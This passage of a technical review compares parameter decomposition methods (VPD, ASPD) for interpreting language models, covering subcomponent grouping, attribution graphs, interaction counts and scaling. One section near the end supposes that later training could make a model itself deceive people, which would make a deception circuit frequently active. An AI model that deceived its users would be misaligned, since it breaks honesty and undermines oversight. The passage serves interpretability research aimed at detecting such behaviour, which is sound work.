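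Which parts are active together also depends on the text. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same language model using only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as target prompts, and found 77 subcomponents. On these prompts, the decomposition made with the full range of text uses at least 1,708. They give this as an example of merging. If two parts of a matrix are always active together on the target text, and their readings never vary, a single rank-one part can replace both. Adding a few prompts that use one part without the other would force the decomposition to separate them.

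### An experiment on grouping

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of how closely two subcomponents are related. The first test used 20 existing decompositions, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD, of the toy networks that compute about 100 functions. Mayner derived the correct groups from the networks' weights. For example, in the networks with several layers, the input parts that handle the same feature in different layers belong in the same group.

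The score was the adjusted Rand index. It considers every pair of items, checks whether two groupings agree on putting the pair together, and corrects for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

The maximum here is the number of pairs each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0. Suppose the correct groups are ABC and DEF, and a method returns AB and CDEF. The correct grouping has six pairs, the method's has seven, and four are in both. We would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 shared pairs by chance, so misplacing one item out of six lowers the index from 1 to (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

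| Measure of relatedness | Mean adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Joint use, with importances as they are | 0.992 |
| Joint use, with importances rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Joint use, with importances rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.012 |

Fisher similarity compares how small changes to two parts would shift the network's output probabilities. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would do best, so it is unlikely that joint use succeeded because the test was designed to favor it. But joint use did much worse with a threshold of 0.01, the default in VPD's own clustering, than with 0.1. Very small importances probably make unrelated parts seem to be used together.

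Mayner supplied the correct number of groups, so the near-perfect score does not show that joint use can find the number of mechanisms. When Mayner tried a range of numbers, the average lead of joint use over Fisher similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.48. These networks are also an easy case because their features appear independently, so the parts for one feature are needed together and seldom needed alongside those for another. For VPD, the test left out all the output matrices, which had failed a quality check. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, joint use did no better than chance, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36.

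Mayner then grouped the subcomponents of the 67-million-weight language model, using about 500,000 tokens of text. The score this time was how much the model's predictions changed when only some groups were present, averaged over a range of sizes, so lower is better.

| Number of groups | Average score |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0094 |
| 1,024 | 0.0080 |
| 2,048 | 0.0107 |
| 4,096 | 0.0118 |

These results don't show that the model has 1,024 mechanisms. Mayner chose the sizes in advance, each double the one before, and the best size could lie between 512 and 2,048 or outside that range. Trials with 128 and 256 groups produced no valid comparison, so smaller numbers remain untested. Groups also score better when they compress the model well, and these need not be the groups that carry out separate computations.

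The averages also combine joint use with two other measures, which did worse by 0.0129 and 0.0109 on the final test texts. If the gaps were similar on the texts used to choose the size, those two measures account for nearly all of the 0.0080. So 1,024 may have been chosen mostly because it suited those two measures.

Mayner also selected groups for particular behaviors and removed them. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups based on joint use made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, and those groups alone almost completely restored the prediction. But in the test on closing brackets and similar symbols, removing the groups based on joint use also badly damaged predictions on unrelated text. The KL divergence on that text was 6.2 higher than after removing groups based on one of the other measures, a large difference given that uniform guessing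 gives at most 10.8. These groups therefore apparently include parts that the model needs for many other predictions.

Mayner's write-up is a shared report with some errors. It expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, and it says Fisher similarity beat only one of the other measures, although its table shows a narrow win over two. The main averages do agree with the detailed results. For simple networks, the experiment supports grouping parts by whether they are used together, but it doesn't determine how many groups there should be.

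### A graph of influences is not the computation

Even a good grouping would not explain what the groups do together. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently used subcomponents. The complete list would be about 80,000 words, as long as a book, and the labels for a typical position would total about 1,640 words. Most labels describe when a subcomponent is important, but not how it combines with others to produce the output.

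To trace connections between subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs. The pathways from "princess" to "her" come from one of these. The strength of the arrow from subcomponent c′ to a later subcomponent c is

attribution(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

where a is a subcomponent's reading, v·x, and g is its causal importance. As in APD, the gradient serves to estimate a part's contribution on one input. The asterisk means that the calculation ignores routes through any other subcomponents, so the arrow measures only direct influence.

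A computational graph would contain the functions themselves, so that one could calculate the output from it. An attribution graph does not contain enough information for this. Suppose two parts feed a neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + b), and a later part reads its result. When both readings are 1, the attributions are the same for two quite different neurons:

| Constant b | Attribution from each part | Result when both readings are 1 | Result when only one reading is 1 and the other is 0 |
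|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first neuron responds to either part, and the second needs both. Someone who had only the graph could not tell which rule the network uses, so they could not predict what happens on another input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this makes their accounts of the model's behavior incomplete. They also note that gradients underestimate influence through a saturated softmax, a problem that also affected APD.

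### How many interactions are there?

The 205 subcomponents in use at a typical position form 20,910 pairs (205 × 204 / 2) and about 1.4 million groups of three, not counting any connections to earlier positions. If most of these combinations had their own effects, a list of the 205 parts would leave out nearly everything one would need to know.

Many pairs should be easy to understand. The matrices that feed MLP neurons and those that compute queries, keys and values take in sums of earlier parts' outputs, apart from a normalization step that rescales the activations. Attention scores are also an exact sum over pairs of query and key parts, as described earlier. Pairs are harder to understand at the neurons and in the softmax, where one part's effect can depend on what others contribute. At the neurons, this happens mainly among parts of the same input matrix. If each of these matrices has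 the average number of parts in use, between eight and nine, it has about 32 pairs. The model's four MLP layers would then have only about 130 pairs in total, but each pair can interact at up to 3,072 neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary measurement of these interactions. For each pair of subcomponents in an MLP input matrix, they multiplied a measure of how strongly the two write to the same neurons by a measure of how often both have large readings on inputs where they matter. They scaled the result so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself equals 1. If two subcomponents write equally strongly to the same neurons, but the second is active on only a tenth of the inputs where the first is, the first one's interaction with the second is 0.1, assuming their readings are the same size when active.

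In layer 0, most scores were far below 1. Many of the larger scores were between subcomponents of the same component, and others came from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. If this holds generally, one could study most groups separately and deal with the few widely connected parts on their own. Layer 1 had many more strong interactions, which the researchers think may be a sign that its decomposition went wrong. Layer 1 also has by far the fewest alive subcomponents.

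The concentration of interactions within components is less informative than it looks. VPD's clustering groups subcomponents that are used together, and joint use is also one of the two factors in the interaction score, so some of the concentration would appear even if the groups had no other significance. The score, which Bushnaq and colleagues call crude, also doesn't measure whether an interaction affects the model's output. Mayner planned a more exact comparison of interactions on the same model, but the groups based on joint use yielded no suitable pairs.

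In theory, training should also keep interactions between parts few. A network that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and a method for counting months in the same layer would make mistakes if the two computations disturbed each other. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD's ablations favor simple interactions too, since it is hard to remove parts freely if they all affect one another. But that argument applies mainly to parts that an input doesn't need. The ablations leave fully important parts intact, so they don't test how these parts, which an explanation has to connect, depend on each other.

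### Short in weights, long in behavior

VPD looks for short descriptions of the weights a network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, and they concede that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for that. They know of no principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they rely on rank and the frequency penalty, though they have no reason to think these are the best measures.

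A small example shows how far the proxy can be off. Let one subcomponent read a single number t and pass it to three ReLU neurons with different constants, and let a second subcomponent combine their results:

ReLU(t) − 2 · ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)

The result rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at t = 2, and stays there. With 3,072 neurons, the same two subcomponents could produce a curve with up to 3,072 bends. That curve could take pages to describe, but the number of subcomponents and the total rank would both still be two. Whether trained networks contain anything so complicated is an empirical question, but we couldn't tell from either number.

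A single subcomponent can also have several roles, which a count of subcomponents would miss. The frequency penalty should split subcomponents that serve two unrelated computations, but the labeling model was still told that positive and negative readings of one subcomponent might have different meanings. Clustering can't correct this because it only merges subcomponents. A position with 205 subcomponents in use could therefore involve fewer than 205 mechanisms if some subcomponents belong together, or more if some have several roles.

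The length of the list also depends on where one draws the line between important and unimportant parts, which is partly a matter of choice. The importance predictor mostly gives yes-or-no answers, but it also gives some fractional values. One can shorten or lengthen the list by moving the threshold for these values, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not train them for this purpose.

They reply to these objections that the subcomponents are a basis for further analysis, not a finished explanation. This defense is reasonable, and VPD has the advantage that its parts, unlike a transcoder's entries, still act through the model's own neurons and attention heads. Researchers can therefore study how the parts interact in the network itself, and they may find that only a few of the 20,910 possible pairs matter.

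The bracket example would be a good place to try. Researchers could write down rules for how the 158 parts combine, calculate the probability of the closing bracket from those rules alone, and see whether the result is close to the model's 0.547. They could then change the kind of bracket and check whether the same rules still work.

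## What do the small-model counts say about large models?

VPD found about 10,000 alive subcomponents in a model with 28 million decomposed weights, and 205 of them were in use at a typical position. Many language models have thousands of times as many weights. Estimating their counts requires knowing how the counts grow with model size, and one measured model isn't enough to determine that rate. The table shows what three invented rates would imply for a model with 1,000 times as many decomposed weights.

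| Growth with the number of weights | Total count | Count per position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 205 |
| In line with the square root | 316,000 | 6,500 |
| In proportion | 10 million | 205,000 |

The two counts could also grow at different rates. If the total grew in proportion to model size and the count per position stayed at 205, the large model would use 0.002% of its parts at each position. If the total stayed at 10,000 and the count per position grew with the square root of model size, it would use 65% of them, and listing the parts in use would rule out few of them. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* argues that language models have room for very many mechanisms, some of them potentially very complicated. That is plausible, but it only sets an upper limit on how many mechanisms a model has.

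### What a series of measurements would need

A usable series would give both counts at several model sizes, with the same kind of text, the same rule for which subcomponents are alive, and decompositions of equal quality. If a larger model needed 400 subcomponents per position, with a smaller loss of accuracy than the 67-million-weight model, it might use more parts at once, or the penalty on importance might have been weaker. Measuring the per-position count at several penalty strengths for every model would distinguish these explanations.

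Robustness is harder to hold fixed because an adversary can combine more idle parts in a larger model. In the earlier example, 10,000 idle parts with effects of 0.001 each could shift a score by 5. With 100,000 such parts, the worst shift would be 50. Unless individual effects shrink as models grow, the same adversarial test becomes stricter, and more parts have to count as important to pass it.

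No such series exists. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest model decomposed on its full range of text, and nobody seems to have decomposed a larger one that way since. The GPT-2 experiment that found 96 active subcomponents doesn't provide a comparable count, because it used an older method and only two sentences.

### The same two prompts at two sizes

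The closest thing to a series comes from Vigouroux and Sharkey, who applied their targeted method to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in two models trained on the same dataset. The numbers of matrices and available subcomponents below follow from their published settings.

| | Four-layer model | Twelve-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights outside the embeddings | 28 million | 85 million |
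| Matrices decomposed | 24 | 72 |
| Subcomponents available | 1,920 | 5,760 |
| Subcomponents found | 77 | 248 |
| Average per matrix | 3.2 | 3.4 |

(Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the 248 as about five per matrix, but dividing by 72 gives 3.4.)

The count grew about as fast as the number of weights, but this is weak evidence that mechanisms multiply in proportion to size, because the prompts probably explain most of the growth. Both prompts begin with "import", and a model that processes text from left to right computes the same activations for that token each time. The two prompts therefore give each matrix at most five different inputs: one for "import", two for the library names and two for "as". Five rank-one parts are enough to reproduce what any matrix does to five inputs, however complicated the matrix is. At five parts per matrix, 120 would be enough for the smaller model and 360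 for the larger one, and the method found 64% and 69% of these numbers. Any model with three times as many matrices could be expected to give a count roughly three times as high.

The training runs also differed. The adversary was added after 80% of training for the smaller model and after 20% for the larger one, and the larger model's run used half the batch size and five times the learning rate.

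On these prompts, the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses at least 1,708 subcomponents across the five distinct positions. That is an average of at least 342 per position, well above the usual 205. The count per position therefore depends on the text even within one model, perhaps because the first few tokens of a text are unusual.

A broader target gives a more useful count. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed what the four-layer model uses for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents, with 89.6 in use per position. A model rebuilt from these parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language tested. The CSS decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition, so repeating it on models of several sizes could be a practical way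 to start a series of counts across model sizes. Those counts would apply only to CSS. They might also be too low, because preliminary evidence suggests that the CSS decomposition missed some redundant mechanisms, and larger models could have more of these.

The experiment on the twelve-layer model is better evidence that the parts stay useful at a larger size than it is about their number. Removing the parts specific to one prompt erased its completion and hardly changed predictions on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions within two pairs of parts, one pair in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP matrix. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". On most other tokens, the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.1. Training had not optimized the parts for this swap, and these were the only two pairs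 they tried, so they did not pick the best result from many attempts, but a short memorized phrase is an easy case.

### Tying weights to activations

Cao and colleagues changed the method to study larger models. They argue that a weight matrix can be split in so many ways that the weights alone can't determine which split is right, but that the model's activations can narrow the choice. ASPD, the method they compared with VPD on edits, therefore ties each part of a matrix to one activation feature.

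The ideal method would measure the connections directly, by removing each part to see which features change, or removing each feature to see which parts are no longer used. Training would then favor parts connected to few features. With 36,864 parts and as many features, this would mean testing about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids these tests by using one list of numbers to represent both which features are active and which parts are in use. An encoder reads the activations in the residual stream and selects a few features, and each selected feature switches on the part with the same index.

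Write x for the input to the matrix W at some position and y = Wx for its output. ASPD approximates the output as

ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. The direction that a part reads, v_c, can differ from the direction that the encoder uses to detect the feature. If the two are the same, and the method doesn't also have to reconstruct the activations, the result is essentially a transcoder for a single matrix. Cao and colleagues include this simpler version in their comparisons.

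ASPD trains on two errors. With r for the activations in the residual stream and r̂ for their reconstruction from the active features, the loss is

L = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · average of ‖r − r̂‖²

The first term makes the active parts reproduce the matrix's output. The second makes the features describe the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. A selection rule like APD's batch top-k keeps an average of 32 features active per position, and a small extra loss revives features that have stopped being used.

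Unlike VPD, ASPD compares outputs at the matrix, so the training signal doesn't pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues think this is why their method works better in deep models. To test the idea, they gave VPD the same kind of local loss.

### VPD on one matrix at a time

For their editing test, Cao and colleagues decomposed an MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in the middle of Qwen-3-8B. They also checked whether a language model could pick out the odd passage, as in the test described earlier, where guessing scores 0.20. Overlap measures how much two parts respond to the same tokens, averaged over many pairs. It is 0 if no two parts share a token and 1 if they all respond to the same tokens.

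| Method | GPT-2 score | GPT-2 overlap | Gemma score | Gemma overlap | Qwen score | Qwen overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On Gemma, the judge could recognize nothing in common among the passages that activate a VPD part, and the parts largely responded to the same tokens. The local loss helped only slightly, so the long path from the matrix to the final output can't fully explain VPD's poor results.

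Cao and colleagues also tested whether a part writes the kind of information it responds to. For each part, they found the feature in the matrix's output that it affected most, and a judge rated how similar the two were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 3. With the rating for random pairs subtracted, ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. The transcoder did about as well as ASPD on all three models.

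Some of VPD's low scores could come from counting every importance above zero, including the tiny ones that made its parts hard to recognize in the small language model. Cao and colleagues checked this by ignoring importances below 0.1. VPD's score then rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on GPT-2, but stayed at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. With both this threshold and the local loss, it reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. They conclude that VPD still failed to produce interpretable parts on the larger models. That conclusion is too strong for the version with both changes, which scored well above chance and beat the transcoder on Gemma, though ASPD still scored far higher.

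### How much does this count against VPD?

Lucius Bushnaq's May 5, 2026 post announcing VPD described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about." Goodfire points out that the method can be applied to any network architecture. But running it on a network doesn't guarantee useful parts, and Cao and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence so far that it may not produce them in larger models. Sharkey, one of VPD's developers, sounded more cautious two months after the announcement, in a paper with Vigouroux on the targeted method. They call scaling up parameter decomposition costly and risky, and note that there would be no known answers to guide the engineering.

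But VPD might have done better with more training or different settings. Each decomposition trained on 2 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the roughly 13 billion in the original VPD run. Cao and colleagues also used the same loss coefficients for VPD on all three models, although the strength of the importance penalty that worked for SPD had varied by a factor of 600 between toy networks. When they adjusted the penalty automatically to reach a target number of active parts, VPD still performed poorly on the larger models. A badly chosen penalty is therefore less likely to be the cause, but the other settings could still be.

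Decomposing one matrix is also a different task from decomposing a whole model. VPD learns which parts matter from changes in the final output, and a single attention matrix may have little effect on that output at most positions, which would give VPD little information about how to split it. In the original run, VPD could ablate parts of all 24 matrices together, which should have made their joint effects easier to detect.

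The results also don't show that VPD gets worse as models grow, because the matrices differed in type and depth from model to model. The transcoder, like VPD, had trouble with the Gemma matrix, scoring 0.29 there but 0.60 on the one from Qwen, the largest model. Isolating the effect of size would require decomposing the same type of matrix at a similar depth in all three models.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether VPD's requirements were at fault. One is that the parts sum to the weights, and another is that the output survive random ablations. The team added each requirement to the transcoder and removed each from VPD with the local loss. The table gives the scores for picking out the odd passage.

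| Version | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder, parts must sum to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Transcoder, output must survive ablations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The same, parts need not sum to the weights | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same, no ablation losses | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the ablation requirement added, the transcoder's score fell almost to the level of guessing. This is weaker evidence against the requirement than it looks, because the experiment added the two requirements separately and VPD relies on having both. When parts sum to the weights, switching the idle ones back on brings the network closer to the original. A transcoder's parts don't have to sum to anything, so switching on thousands of idle ones can add an arbitrary error. The experiment also used only random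 ablations, because Cao and colleagues could not add adversarial ones without substantially changing the transcoder. Removing the ablation losses from VPD made little difference on Gemma and Qwen and lowered the score on GPT-2, so those losses don't explain VPD's failure on the larger models.

### Why 32 active parts is not a finding

ASPD's success with larger models doesn't provide the missing data points, because ASPD uses however many active parts per position the researchers choose, in this case 32. They also chose in advance the total number of parts available, 24,576 for the GPT-2 matrix and 36,864 for each of the other two. The published comparison describes all the methods as using an average of 32, but nothing kept plain VPD at that number. Only the versions with the local loss had their penalty adjusted toward it.

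In another experiment, Cao and colleagues used ASPD to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 parts available in each, or 442,368 in total. At 32 active parts per matrix, that comes to 2,304 per position. Because this total is just 72 × 32 and not a measurement, it isn't evidence that the count grows steeply with model size, even though it is 11 times VPD's figure for the four-layer model.

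ASPD also drops the requirements that would connect a count to the network's own mechanisms. Its parts need not sum to the weights, and it doesn't test what happens when inactive parts are added back. This allows feature splitting, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge the ablation loss is designed to prevent.

Their main case study shows what ASPD can do and why its total is hard to interpret. It examines how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, and ASPD found parts inside these heads with recognizable roles. In a head that detects repeated patterns, one query part responds to names and one key part responds to the token after a name. Removing this pair from the weights eliminated the head's attention from the second "John" to the word after the first.

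ASPD found no part specific to the token after "John", and Cao and colleagues suggest that more parts per matrix might reveal such fine distinctions. They also found many parts that respond to tokens after a name, though only a few mattered for the prediction, and they mention feature splitting as a possible reason. If a larger dictionary would produce more such parts, we can't treat the 442,368 available parts as an estimate of how many mechanisms GPT-2 has.

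### Circuits that are almost always in use

A reader commenting on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues objected that even a reliable method would have trouble if large models used most of their important mechanisms all the time. The reader understood parameter decomposition to depend on components that affect only a small share of tokens, and suspected that the circuits most worth understanding are useful on many tokens. One example was a circuit that helps a model write a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught. In a model trained only to predict text, this circuit might be active on one token in 10,000. If later training led the model itself to deceive people, the circuit could be active much more often.

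The objection concerns circuits at the high end of this range, which are active nearly everywhere. The low end isn't a problem for VPD, because a circuit used on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times in each training batch of 32,768 positions.

One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find such components, and gave the previous-token pair as an example. The developer expected trouble only when many circuits in one layer are in use on every token. If the circuits are sometimes used separately, telling them apart should lower the training loss, but the developer did not know whether VPD could currently do this for very frequently used circuits.

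A small calculation supports the argument about the loss. Suppose two rank-one circuits, A and B, lie in the same matrix. The same matrix can also be written as the sum of two other rank-one parts that each mix A and B, so that an input needing either circuit generally needs both mixed parts. If A is needed at a share p_A of positions, B at a share p_B, and both at a share p_AB, the average number of parts in use is

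separate: p_A + p_B

mixed: 2(p_A + p_B − p_AB)

The difference is p_A + p_B − 2p_AB, which is the share of positions where exactly one of the circuits is needed. If the circuits are used independently and equally often, this gives:

| Share of positions where each circuit is needed | Parts in use, separate | Parts in use, mixed | Saving from separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
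| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The saving is the same for circuits used 1% of the time as for those used 99% of the time, so frequent use does not in itself prevent VPD from separating them. Separation depends on how often one circuit is needed without the other. The developer made the same exception for circuits that are always used together. This could be serious in practice, because a circuit for deceiving someone and a circuit for tracking what that person knows might well be needed at the same positions.

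In the last row, the number of parts in use is right whichever way the matrix is split, but the mixed parts would have no clear meaning. A count from a large model could therefore be accurate even if the individual parts were useless for understanding the model.

The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse in general, but thought small ones might still have satisfying sparse explanations because the world they model can probably be described sparsely. Whether the same holds for large models is an empirical question. Researchers could help answer it by decomposing models of different sizes and measuring what share of subcomponents is important at, say, more than half of all positions, and whether that share rises with model size.

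### Models that may not need decomposing

Another approach is to train models whose existing units are easier to understand, such as weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces nearly all weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether each remaining weight has a recognizable role, without using any decomposition.

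They set a single weight in an MLP layer to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises cross-entropy by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0009, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, so it scores 0.80 and passes the threshold of 0.75. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all positions as too broad.

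The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules and the share that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
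| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse and dense story models share an architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from sparsity. The exact percentages are less certain. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved some results by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the models stayed the same. The rules also had to be simple tests on nearby tokens, so a weight whose role depends on meaning or distant text would fail even if that role were clear.

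Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that sparse models need no decomposition step. Skipping it avoids the question of whether the learned parts reflect the network or the training objective that produced them. So far, this approach works for a minority of the nonzero weights in sparse models and hardly at all in dense models, so there is still a reason to look for better units in dense models.

A model with sparse weights also doesn't necessarily use few parts per input. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that activation sparsity means each feature is active only occasionally, while weight sparsity means most weights are zero, so most features are not connected. A network with 10,000 nonzero weights could use all of them on every input. VPD's count per position is closer to activation sparsity.

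Individual neurons may also be natural units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a computation as sparsely as learned features do, which suggests that MLP layers may need less decomposing than many researchers assumed. But even a neuron with a clear role can have parts worth separating. In the sparse Python model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds mainly to numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

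VPD could in principle confirm that neurons are the right units. The weights leading into one neuron form a rank-one matrix that reads one direction and writes only to that neuron, so VPD could return one subcomponent per neuron if that gave the lowest loss. Researchers could check what share of VPD's MLP subcomponents write mainly to a single neuron, and whether that share changes in larger models. Attention matrices would still need a separate decomposition, because their computations can be spread over several heads.
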